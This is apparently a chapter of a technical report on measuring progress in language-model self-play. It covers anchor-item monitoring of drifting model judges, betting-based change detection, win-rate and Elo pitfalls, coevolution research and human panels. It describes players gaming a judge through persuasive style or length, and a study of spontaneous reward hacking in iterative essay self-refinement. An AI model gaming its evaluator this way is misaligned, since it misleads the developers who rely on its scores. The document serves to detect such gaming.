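These players may not have changed enough to make their judges unreliable. Li and colleagues trained their frozen judge on about 560,000 labelled answers from an earlier stage of the same training, and they started the player from a version only 100 steps older than the judge. A judge trained on a few thousand answers from a much weaker player would have less relevant training data.

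## Continuous monitoring with human-labelled anchor items

Developers can easily run a before-and-after test if they know when the judge changed, but often they don't. Many judges are commercial models accessed online, and the provider can change the model behind a name without announcing it. In June 2026, Li published a monitoring method for this situation, intended for companies that use a language model to judge a chatbot or similar product.

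Anchor items are fixed answers with fixed human scores. At a steady rate, such as after every fifth new answer, the current judge scores a random anchor, and the software records the gap between its score and the human score. Li proves that a shift in the average gap larger than chance would explain must come from the judge, because the answers and human scores never change. The judge can also change without shifting the average, because greater leniency on some anchors can cancel greater strictness on others.

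The human labels contribute less to this test than one might expect. Subtract the old gap from the new one, and they cancel:

(new score − label) − (old score − label) = new score − old score

Saved scores are therefore enough to detect a change in the judge, as in a before-and-after test. The human labels show whether the judge became more accurate. For example, Zhang and Yang found that the older Qwen judge had scored sound proposals too low, so the newer version's leniency was probably in part a correction.

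### The trouble with checking repeatedly

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the developer runs it once, on a sample size chosen in advance. Running it after every reading raises that chance. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which the true effect was zero and applied the usual test after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th. In about 35% of the simulations, the result was significant at least once. According to *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), the false-alarm rate approaches 100% as monitoring continues indefinitely.

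Statisticians have warned since at least the 1940s against checking whether results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data, as *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) recounts. The paper also cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to doing this. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) describes the same problem in online A/B tests, where companies watch a dashboard while comparing two versions of a product.

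It is easy to make the same mistake with a dashboard of judge scores. Li applied a z-test to a rolling window of anchor readings after each new reading, which Li describes as standard industry practice. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

### Betting that the judge has changed

Li's alternative treats the evidence as a gambler's winnings. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the judge has become more lenient. Let *g* be the latest gap, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let *q* be the original judge's average gap over all the anchors. Each reading multiplies the gambler's money by

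1 + λ(g − q)

where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler chooses λ before seeing the reading and keeps it small enough that the money can't fall below zero. A separate gambler bets that the judge has become stricter, with q − g in place of g − q.

If the judge hasn't changed, *g* equals *q* on average, so the average multiplier is 1 whatever the size of the bet. This makes the game fair, so a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. If the chance were 2%, a gambler who stopped at £100 would finish with at least £2 on average, but the average in a fair game can't exceed the starting £1.

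This limit covers all the checks a developer might make, taken together, so checking after each reading doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm. In the survey simulations, a test of this kind kept false alarms below 5% with the same repeated checks.

Li's main dataset has five rubrics: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Betting in both directions on each rubric makes ten bets. Each bet is allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the total chance to at most 10%. The alarm therefore sounds when any bet reaches 100 times its starting stake.

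How long does that take? Suppose that the rescaled gap on one rubric is exactly 0.03 above its baseline at every reading and that λ stays at 1. The money then grows by 3% per reading, and the number of readings *n* needed for an alarm follows from

1.03ⁿ = 100, so n = log 100 / log 1.03 ≈ 156

With one anchor for every five new answers, the alarm comes after about 780 answers. Rescaling halves the gaps, so a shift of 0.03 means the judge's scores rose by 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-4 scale.

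Noise slows the growth. If the readings alternated between 0.1 above and 0.1 below the same shifted average, the alarm would need about 185 readings instead of 156. A larger λ speeds the growth when the judge has changed but increases the losses from noise. Li's software sets λ from past readings, raising it when they have consistently departed from the baseline.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that a bet may have little money left if it has run for a long time before the judge changes. With λ fixed at 1, a thousand readings that alternate between 0.1 above and 0.1 below an unchanged baseline would reduce £1 to less than a penny, which would then have to grow about 15,000-fold to reach £100. Li's adjustable bet loses less, but it responds more slowly after a long quiet period because it averages over past readings.

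In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) solve this by starting a new £1 bet at every reading and adding up the money in all the bets. The guarantee is weaker because each reading brings in new money. With the alarm set at £1,000, a judge that never changes will still cause a false alarm eventually, but the average wait is at least 1,000 readings.

### A changed product or a changed judge?

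When the scores of new answers fall, a company needs to know whether its product got worse or the judge became stricter. Li therefore runs another set of bets on the new answers, which raises an alarm if quality seems to have dropped. The two alarms lead to one of three verdicts:

- **None:** neither alarm sounds.
- **System:** the product alarm sounds, and the anchor alarm stays silent for a set waiting period.
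- **Judge:** the anchor alarm sounds, either before the product alarm or within the waiting period.

If the product and the judge both changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because scores from a changed judge are poor evidence about the product.

A stricter judge gives lower scores to new answers as well as anchors, so it can set off both alarms. The rule then wrongly blames the product if

time of product alarm + waiting period < time of anchor alarm

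Scoring anchors more often makes a company less likely to blame the product for a change in the judge. Having the judge score more of the new answers makes this mistake more likely, because the product alarm then sounds sooner. A company that improves its product monitoring without adding anchor readings may therefore make the mistake more often. A longer waiting period also reduces these mistakes, and its main drawback is that it delays any "system" verdict.

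### Two changes of judge

Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries, all with human ratings. The original judge was a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li ran 60 simulated streams for each condition, each containing 1,200 items, with the change after the 300th.

In one test, replacing the original judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on four of the five rubrics for assistant answers.

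| Number of anchors | Frequency | Anchor readings after the change | Caught, assistant answers | Caught, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 20 | 45 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 1 in 8 | about 112 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 1 in 5 | 180 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The idealised bet explains this pattern fairly well. The alarm sounds at £100, and at 3% growth per reading, £1 becomes about £4 after 45 readings, £27 after 112 and £204 after 180. The number of readings therefore probably mattered more than the number of anchors, though Li increased both together. With 200 anchors, the median delay on assistant answers was 498 items. In Li's comparison with other tests, the detection rate is 97% instead of 100%, apparently because two of the 60 alarms sounded before the judge had changed.

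The other test kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge but used a stricter prompt, with an instruction to choose the lower score when unsure between two. Scores for assistant answers fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on every rubric except verbosity. With 200 anchors and a waiting period of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 streams. A waiting period of 300 items reduced this to 10. On the summaries, where scores fell further, the longer wait reduced the errors from 5 to 0. A larger change in the judge is easier to attribute because it shows up sooner in the anchor scores.

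Too few anchor readings can make the verdict misleading. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and left the product alone, using 50 anchors at a rate of one in twenty wrongly produced the verdict "system" in 48 of 60 streams. With 200 anchors at one in five, this never happened. The product alarm also missed 17 of 60 real drops in the quality of assistant answers, so a verdict of "none" is weak evidence that the product is unchanged.

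Li also tuned Page–Hinkley, an older change-detection test, on 60 streams without any change and compared it with the bets. Both methods kept false alarms on assistant answers below 10%, but Page–Hinkley detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of streams.

These results come from very few real changes. The 60 streams in each condition reuse one set of saved scores, so "60 of 60" means the method reliably caught one replacement, not 60 different ones.

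The task is also easier with saved scores, because an unchanged judge then gives an anchor the same score every time. A real judge's scores vary, so developers have to estimate the baseline *q*, and an error in *q* looks like a change in the judge. If *q* is off by 0.005, the noise-free bet with λ at 1 will raise a false alarm after about 920 readings. Averaging several scorings of each anchor reduces the error in *q* but can't eliminate it.

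Watching only the average also misses some changes. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a different correctness score to 30% of the assistant answers, but the average fell by only 0.008. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation. The average can also hide a large change on one topic, since a shift of 0.3 on a tenth of the anchors moves it by only 0.03. Li pooled the topics because separate bets on each would have fewer readings and need a higher alarm level. Donoghue and Sgammato compare scores separately for each original score, which would reveal a judge that had started scoring weak answers lower and strong ones higher.

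### Anchors in a self-play loop

Li did not test self-play, so applying the method there is an inference. The main difference is that self-play developers usually know when the judge changes, because they schedule its updates. Instead of waiting for a betting test to detect a change, they can rescore the whole anchor set at each update, much as in the 200-call audit of the previous section.

Repeated testing is still a problem over many rounds. Running a 5% test in each of 20 rounds gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Either dividing the 5% among the rounds or continuing a single bet through all of them fixes this. Developers should also compare each judge with the first one as well as with its predecessor, because a drift of 0.01 per round is easy to miss from one round to the next but adds up to 0.2 after 20 rounds.

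Continuous monitoring is more useful for a judge that an outside company runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection to detect silent model changes by providers. This caught only one problem, a model that its provider had withdrawn. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends repeating such a check after any change in numerical precision or decoding settings, which can alter a judge's output even when the model is the same.

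Developers would also need to interpret Li's verdicts differently. A loop that retrains the judge every round might get the verdict "judge" nearly every time. Developers would then be right not to trust the rise in score, but they wouldn't know whether the player had improved. To find out, they would still need the old judge to score the new answers, as in the cross-scoring table.

The verdict "system" doesn't establish a real gain either. If the product alarm were set to detect rising scores, a player that games an unchanged judge, as Zhou's did, would also get that verdict.

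Li's product alarm detects only falling scores. Self-play developers are more concerned about a lenient judge that raises scores, so they would also need an alarm for rising scores. It is an open question whether the anchors would reveal such a judge before developers mistook the higher scores for progress, because in Li's tests a more lenient judge could not set off the product alarm.

### Keeping anchors out of training

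If the judge trains on the anchors, it can learn their labels without becoming more accurate on anything else. The gap on the anchors then shrinks, and the judge looks better than it is. Yuan and colleagues' worked examples of grading are unsuitable as anchors for their loop because the model learned to grade from them. In a loop like theirs, where one model is both player and judge, developers also have to keep the anchor questions out of the player's training. Using the anchors to choose between candidate judges causes a milder version of the same problem.

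A judge should not be able to tell anchors from ordinary items. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta puts unannounced test items into its human reviewers' normal work. Developers can do the same for a model judge by giving anchors the usual prompt and format and mixing them with new answers.

Even secret anchors can become outdated. After several rounds, the player may write in a style that no anchor contains. A judge retrained to favour that style, as could happen in the loop that Shi and colleagues built, might still score the old anchors as before. The anchors would then show no drift, even though the judge now scored answers in the new style much higher.

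A judge can perform much worse on current material than its tests suggest. Luo and Gao's judge had been in use for more than a year, and the tests of its separate parts looked acceptable. But when they first compared it with audited human labels on live conversations, it was no better than chance at detecting failures caused by the AI agent's own limitations. Its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate (J in the theory section) was −0.022. J later rose to 0.550, but the labelling guidelines, the judge and the human reviewers' training had all changed in the meantime, so the cause is unclear.

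### Replacing anchors without breaking the record

Outdated anchors can be replaced with newly labelled items. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label about 300 items every week, with extra weight on the newest. The system checks whether the judge's result falls within the range of at least three human raters. This measures the judge on current material, but if the result gets worse from one week to the next, the cause could be a change in either the judge or the items. Luo and Gao keep one set that they regularly renew and a static one for testing new releases of the judge.

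When developers replace a fixed set, both the old and the new anchors need scores from the same judge. Here is an invented example on a ten-point scale, showing how far the judge's average score is above the human one:

| | Old anchors | New anchors |
|---|---|---|
| **Old judge** | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **New judge** | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The full table shows that 0.4 of the rise from 0.3 to 1.0 comes from the choice of anchors, because the old judge was already more lenient towards the new set. The change of judge added 0.1 on the old answers and 0.3 on the new ones, so the new judge is more lenient than the old one, mainly towards recent answers. Testing with the old anchors alone would have shown only the 0.1 increase. Developers who replaced the judge and the anchors at the same time would see only the total rise and might attribute all 0.7 points to the judge.

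A replacement could go like this:

1. People label a selection of good and bad answers from recent players, following the same instructions as before. Their own standards may have drifted, so they should also relabel some old anchors.
2. The current judge scores both sets several times, which gives the new set its baseline.
3. Developers keep both sets through at least one update of the judge.
4. They retire part of the old set and keep the rest as a link to earlier rounds.

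Any bet on the new set starts again at £1. Each restart brings a new risk of a false alarm, so developers who expect several replacements should divide the error budget among them in advance. They should also finish the overlap before they lose access to the old judge, which its provider may withdraw.

Exam boards link two sittings of an exam in a similar way, by having markers rescore old answers. Kim, Walker and McHale (2008) found in *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests* that this method gave about as much error as comparing equivalent groups of examinees. Self-play has no equivalent groups, so it has to rely on rescored answers.

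If developers discarded the anchors whose scores change, they would lose the evidence of drift, and the remaining anchors would make any judge look stable. Discarding such questions is common in exams because exam methods treat changes in the questions as errors. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains that shared questions distort the scale if they behave differently for different groups, and that some procedures remove these questions until the remaining set is stable. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) simulates a pool of 500 questions in which new questions replace any that seem to have changed.

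Better reasons to retire an anchor are that its label is wrong, it has leaked into the training data, or its answer is so unlike the player's current work that it reveals little about how the judge treats that work. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses a related problem in testing models directly. When a model is too strong or too weak for a fixed set of questions, the paper's method generates new ones near the limit of the model's ability and places them on the original difficulty scale. Anchors for a steadily improving player should likewise include some answers better than any it can write yet.

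## Win rates against fixed and moving opponents

Anchor items test the judge. To measure the player, many developers count how often the judge prefers the current player's answers to those of the previous round's player. This comparison is easy to run because the loop already has both players. But the opponent changes every round, so a player that always beats its predecessor may still make little or no overall progress.

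Suppose that five successive players each win 60% of their comparisons with the player before. The Elo system, best known for rating chess players, converts a win rate *p* into a difference in rating:

difference = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

For 60% this is about 70 points, so five such wins add up to about 352 points. Running the formula backwards gives the win rate that the last player should have over the first:

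1 / (1 + 10^(−352/400)) ≈ 88%

The Bradley–Terry model gives the same result, because Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. In both, the odds of winning multiply along the chain, so five steps at odds of 1.5 to 1 give overall odds of about 7.6 to 1.

Adding up the points assumes that strength is a single number and that every round measures it in the same way. Suppose developers compare the last player with the first directly, and each wins half the time. Luck is unlikely to explain this result, because with 100 independent comparisons per round, sampling error would put the predicted win rate between about 76% and 95%. Either the players have cycled, with later ones losing to earlier ones, or the judge has changed.

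One frozen judge can help to decide which. Six players make 15 pairs, so 200 prompts judged in both orders take 6,000 verdicts. Three patterns are easy to interpret:

| Each player against the one before | Last player against the first | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% | About 88% | Steady progress by the frozen judge's standard; the judge that gave 50% had changed |
| About 60% | About 50% | A cycle under one unchanging standard |
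| About 50% | About 50% | The five wins came from changes in the judge |

The last pattern could occur in a loop like Shi and colleagues', which trains each new judge to rank the latest player's answers above the previous player's. Real results will often fall between the patterns in the table.

A cycle under a frozen judge may come from the judge itself. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts on which a judge preferred model A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4-Turbo did this on 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when they were close in strength, as successive self-play players usually are. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did it on 21% to 23% of prompts.

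These inconsistencies mostly averaged out. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models. They found no complete cycle in the overall win rates when it judged every pair in both orders, but a few when it judged each pair once in a random order. A few inconsistent verdicts are therefore unlikely to turn an expected win rate of 88% into 50%, at least with a competent judge. Scoring answers one at a time rules out this kind of cycle, because average scores always form a single order.

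### The Red Queen effect

Researchers who evolve computer programs met the same problem decades ago. In competitive coevolution, programs improve by competing with other programs that are also changing, as simulated predators and prey do. The programs with the highest fitness, meaning the best results, produce the next generation.

Richter (2018), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, distinguishes subjective from objective fitness. Subjective fitness is a program's result against the opponents it met. Objective fitness is its overall quality, which researchers often estimate by averaging its results over many possible opponents. A win rate against the previous round's player is subjective fitness, while a real gain is a rise in objective fitness.

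A player's win rate and Elo rating can move in opposite directions. In Richter's worked example of a five-player tournament, one player won four games in the first round and three in the second. Its Elo rating rose after both rounds, from 1600 to 1630 and then to 1642, because even three wins were more than expected from its rating.

Biologists call a related pattern the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in place. If predators and prey improve at the same rate, the predators' success stays flat. It would also stay flat if neither side improved, and it would rise if the prey got worse. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) therefore describes graphs of this relative fitness over time as "effectively meaningless".

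In a rock–paper–scissors experiment that demonstrated cycling, two populations of 20 players evolved against each other for 256 generations. Each player had its own probabilities of choosing rock, paper or scissors. The best policy is to choose each a third of the time. But when one population leaned towards paper, the other gained by playing more scissors, so the first then gained by playing more rock. The populations returned to where they had started about every 40 generations. Selection kept favouring players that did better against their current opponents, but this produced no lasting improvement.

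### Testing players against their ancestors

In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon distinguish three kinds of progress. A player makes local progress if it does better than its predecessors against current opponents, historical progress if it does so against past opponents, and global progress if it does so against all possible opponents. Beating the previous round's player is evidence only of local progress.

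A CIAO plot ("current individual against ancestral opponents") tests for historical progress. After a run ends, researchers match the best program of each generation against the best opponents from that generation and each earlier one. They draw the results as a triangular grid of shaded cells. Steady progress should appear as a smooth gradient, with the most lopsided wins against the oldest opponents, while regular cycling should appear as diagonal bands.

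Cartlidge and Bullock examined 22 published plots. Eight showed progress, four showed none, ten had an irregular tartan pattern, and none had regular bands. Their experiments showed that either irregular cycling or random drift can produce tartan, so the plot alone isn't enough to identify the cause. They recommend also tracking what the players do, such as how often the best ones choose rock. In language-model self-play, developers could track answer length, formatting and favourite phrases to see whether an abandoned style keeps returning.

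A master tournament matches every generation's champion against every other generation's, so champions also face future opponents. This gives some evidence about global progress, because a program can't have adapted to opponents that did not yet exist. The number of matches grows with the square of the number of generations. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon reduced it by a factor of 100 by using only about every tenth champion from a run of 500 generations.

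In one experiment, two populations of creatures competed for control of a cube. In one run, an early champion could beat every champion sampled from the opposing population over the whole run. Its own population still replaced it with a creature that did better against the current opponent, and later opponents defeated that replacement. A self-play loop could discard its best player in the same way, so it makes sense to save every version and include them all in the final comparison.

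Counting wins in a master tournament can also mislead. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy A that beats 499 of 500 opponents and a strategy B that beats 498. A ranks higher even if it loses to B. The paper instead uses a dominance tournament, which adds a new champion to a list only if it beats every champion already there. This requires far fewer contests and makes a simple cycle easy to spot. If the list contains rock and then paper, scissors can't join, because it loses to rock. But the list leaves out most of the run's history, and a program not on the list may still beat the latest one added.

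### Opponents from independent runs

All these tests use opponents from a single run, and those opponents may share blind spots. To check for this, Miconi and Channon tested champions from two runs against one another. Several champions had beaten every sampled opponent in their own run, but only some of them did well against the 150 champions from the other three populations. One population that included champions with perfect records in their own run did worse overall than a population that had no such champions.

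Training against past opponents can make this problem worse. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano in which some robots evolved against all previous champions and others only against recent ones. The robots that faced all previous champions were better at beating their ancestors, but in the more complex settings they tended to lose to the robots that faced only recent ones. Likewise, if a language-model player trains against its predecessors, its win rate over them is no longer an independent measure.

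Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, ran a much longer test with simulated predator and prey robots. They compared three algorithms over 150,000 generations, with five runs of each. In the plain version, all 80 predators evolved against all 80 prey. The main alternative worked in phases of 100 generations:

1. Ten robots evolved against ten selected opponents.
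2. The researchers' program then tested the evolved robots against all 80 opponents, including the 70 that had played no part in that phase.
3. It kept the best 80 from the old population and the newly evolved robots together, which removed those that had improved against the ten but got worse against the rest.

The plain version showed no evidence of historical or global progress. Its robots did not do significantly better against ancient opponents than against current ones, and later robots were no better than their ancestors against opponents from the final generation. With only five runs, the tests could have missed a small improvement.

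The alternative produced historical progress until generation 130,000 for predators and 140,000 for prey. Against opponents from the last generation, predators improved until generation 80,000 and prey until 120,000. Yet the predators' average score against current prey fell over the run because the prey improved faster. At the end, predators averaged about 0.25 out of 1 against current prey and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000.

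Opponents used in selecting the winners are part of training, even if nobody trains against them directly. Simione and Nolfi got stronger evidence from a separate test, which matched these robots against opponents from the other algorithms. Both predators and prey did significantly better against robots from the plain version than against robots evolved by their own method.

A follow-up, *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), compared four improved algorithms over ten runs each. All four made progress overall, but only a version of Simione and Nolfi's method improved in every phase. The researchers then tested the champion predator from each run against 40 champion prey from all the runs. Predators from the Simione and Nolfi version averaged 0.57, compared with 0.28 for those evolved against a simple archive of past champions.

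One of the successful predators still had a serious weakness against a particular prey, whose back-and-forth movement made the predator spin harmlessly on the spot. A failure like this barely changes an average over 40 opponents, so it is worth reporting a player's worst result alongside its average.

Testing against opponents from independent runs is less reliable in language-model self-play than in the robot studies. In those studies, the simulator determines whether a predator has touched its prey, whereas a language model's win depends on a judge. If several runs use the same judge, each may discover the same tricks for fooling it. Later players would then beat opponents from other runs more often than earlier players did, even without getting better at the task. Opponents from runs that trained with different judges would be better, though some tricks work on several judges.

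### How well the score tracks quality

Objective fitness correlation is the correlation between the score used for selection (subjective fitness) and real quality (objective fitness) among the programs of one generation. A value of 1 means the two agree perfectly, and a negative value means selection tends to favour the worse programs.

Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, tested coevolution on a problem small enough to check completely. Each rule updated a row of nine cells, each on or off, and had to bring every cell to the state that most cells had started in. A population of 100 rules evolved against 64 starting rows, which also evolved to become harder, and the researchers measured objective fitness on all 512 possible starting rows.

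The correlation started high because the first 64 rows were a random sample of all possible rows. It fell as the rows became less representative, and was sometimes negative in single runs. A self-play loop that writes its own prompts could lose accuracy in the same way, even if the judge doesn't change.

Yo and de Jong compared four scoring methods, with ten runs each. One method kept the correlation highest and produced the best rules. It combined the share of rows a rule solved with a bonus for telling apart rows that few other rules could distinguish. It also gave starting rows credit for separating good rules from bad ones, as well as for being hard. On a second problem, the same method produced the best programs of the four, but the correlation showed no clear pattern.

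In a self-play loop, developers could calculate this correlation each round on a sample of answers that have a hidden answer key or human ratings. A fall would show that the training score had become a worse guide to quality. The correlation stays the same when a judge becomes equally lenient towards every answer, so developers would still need a separate check for leniency.

### A fixed reference answer

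Language-model developers usually avoid moving opponents by comparing every model with the same reference answers. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test with 805 instructions, a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo.

A player can still raise its win rate by writing longer answers, as *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training, notes. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for this:

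1. A logistic regression learns to predict the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers.
2. The regression then predicts each preference again with the difference in length set to zero.
3. The average of these predictions is the length-controlled win rate.

In a simplified, invented example, the player's quality adds 0.4 to its log-odds of winning, and the extra length of its responses adds 0.5. The player wins 71% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 60%.

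According to *RainbowPO*, this correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the corrected score ranks different models well, but weaker evidence that it is reliable for a player trained against a similar judge, because that player may have learned to sound confident or flattering without writing more. The correction can also remove a real gain if longer answers are better because they add useful content.

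The choice of reference can also change how models rank, as Xu and colleagues found. When they compared every pair of models and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.82 to 0.86. A loop with a handful of rounds produces few enough models to compare every pair.

### Why a middling opponent is more informative

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of common opponent in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They call this opponent an "anchor", which is different from the anchor items in the previous section. Five judges compared all pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts, giving 866,250 judgments. The researchers then checked how well the ranking obtained with each model as the only opponent matched the ranking from all pairs.

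The strongest and weakest models were the worst opponents for ranking the other models. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the rank correlation was 0.96 when the opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, and 0.82 when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest. Because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, those prompts did little to help rank the others.

The choice of opponent affected the correlation with human rankings about as much as the choice of judge. When the five judges compared all pairs, the correlations of the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. Changing only the opponent changed the correlation by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge.

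The Elo formula shows why lopsided contests are uninformative. The table gives the effect of the same 70-point improvement from different starting points, and the number of comparisons needed to measure a rating equally precisely:

| Win rate before | Win rate after | Comparisons needed, relative to an even contest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1 |
| 80% | 86% | 1.6 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 5.3 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 25 |

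The last column comes from p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and approaches zero as p nears 0% or 100%. Steady progress can therefore look like a slowdown when measured against a fixed opponent. In the earlier example, if the players really gained 70 points per round, their win rates over the first player would be 60%, 69%, 77%, 84% and 88%, rising by less each round.

Detecting small improvements also takes more prompts than most tests contain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the two get different results on it against the common opponent. If one model does better on 55% of informative prompts and the other on 45%, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On average, 61% of prompts were informative with the best opponent and 45% with o3, so the benchmark would need 1,012 and 1,372 prompts respectively,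 but it has 750.

The researchers recommend direct comparisons when there are only two or three models or when one is a natural baseline. For example, a frozen judge should compare the players from rounds 4 and 5 directly to find out whether the later one is better. A common opponent is more useful for following a long run.

Whether an opponent is mediocre depends on the models under test, so a good opponent at the start of training may be too weak by the end. Replacing it makes earlier and later win rates hard to compare, but a pool of opponents with a range of strengths avoids the need for a replacement. Suppose the first player wins 80%, 50% and 20% of its comparisons with three opponents. After a gain of about 240 Elo points, it should win 94%, 80% and 50%, so the strongest opponent is now the most informative.

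If the player becomes too strong for every opponent in the pool, developers can add a stronger opponent and match it against several saved players under the same frozen judge. They should then fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the results, because a simple average of win rates would fall as soon as the harder opponent joined, even if the player had not changed.

### When the judge inflates the win rate

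A fixed pool removes the moving opponent, but the win rate still depends on the judge. Suppose that people prefer the player's answers in exactly half of its comparisons with a fixed reference. The judge agrees with them in 90% of the comparisons the player should win, and wrongly favours the player in 20% of those it should lose. The measured win rate is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%

Now suppose that the player learns a persuasive style that raises the judge's mistakes in its favour from 20% to 50%, while people's preferences stay the same. The win rate becomes

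0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%

This is an apparent gain of about 112 Elo points with no real improvement. A change in the judge could produce the same 70% win rate if the new judge gave more weight to a style the player already had.

Having the new judge compare the old player's saved answers with the same references would show whether the judge had changed, but not whether the new player's answers are better or only more persuasive.

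A decoy opponent could help answer that last question. Developers would rewrite the first player's answers to be longer and more confident without adding content, then include the rewrites in the pool. If the judge often prefers the rewrites to the originals, style alone can raise the win rate. A player that beats the originals but not the rewrites may have learned little besides style. The decoy can only reveal tricks that the developers thought to include, so a player that beats it could still be exploiting another one.

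## Human panels as the outside measure

Unlike a decoy opponent, people can notice tricks that the developers did not think of, and for essays or advice, their opinion is often what the developers care about most. But human panels are slow and expensive, and they also make mistakes.

### Five rounds of revision

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison of a model judge with a human panel. They did not train any model, but used separate prompts to make one model act as both author and judge. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times.

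The researchers hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities, gave them the judge's rubric and shuffled all the essay versions together. Three annotators rated each essay. No annotator saw two versions from the same sequence, so none could credit an essay for improving on its last draft.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

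Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each version in a new conversation, without the earlier drafts and comments. Those scores stayed close to the human ones. The weights, rubric and essays were the same, so the inflation must have come from the conversation history. If the author had found a style that GPT-3.5 overrates in general, the judge in the new conversation would have overrated it too. The effect is therefore closer to referee drift than to gaming, although no weights changed.

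In one published sequence, the scores followed the text only loosely. After a rewrite that mostly replaced words with synonyms, the judge's score for detail rose from 5 to 8. Two rounds later the author returned its previous version unchanged, and the score fell from 9 to 7. Some of this is chance, because the model's output was partly random.

Pan and colleagues let each role see either one or three earlier rounds. The judge's scores were inflated relative to the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, but each arrangement had only 23 essay sequences, so the test could have missed a real gap. The researchers suspect that a shared conversation leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

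GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Its scores were higher than the human ones in the middle rounds, but the human scores were rising by the end. Both models are now old, so these results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models. A self-play loop can avoid the problem by having the judge score every answer in a new conversation.

### Building a panel

*EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with human experts on business decisions, acknowledges that a different group of raters would give different numbers. Newer models are also hard to add later, because the original experts may no longer be available. Developers can avoid both problems by saving the answers from every round and having one panel judge them all at the end.

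The panel should see the rounds in random order. If raters judge round 1 first and round 5 last, their tiredness or changing taste will look like a change in the player. Raters shouldn't know which round an answer came from, and the newer answer should appear first in half of the pairwise comparisons. Blinding is never perfect, because raters may learn to recognise the later player's style.

The prompts should be new to both the player and the judge, so that the panel doesn't reward memorised answers. Asking for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy, depth and style also helps. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a panel that rated only grammar would have agreed with the judge that the essays kept improving.

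Developers shouldn't use the same panel results to choose a version of the player and to report how good it is. Suppose five saved versions are all exactly as good as the baseline, and the panel compares each one with the baseline 200 times. Chance alone will spread their win rates around 50%, and the highest of the five will be about 54% on average. A fair test of the chosen version needs new prompts and new verdicts.

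### How many comparisons?

For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent comparisons needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ²

where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.25 is the variance of a verdict that could go either way.

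| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 196 |
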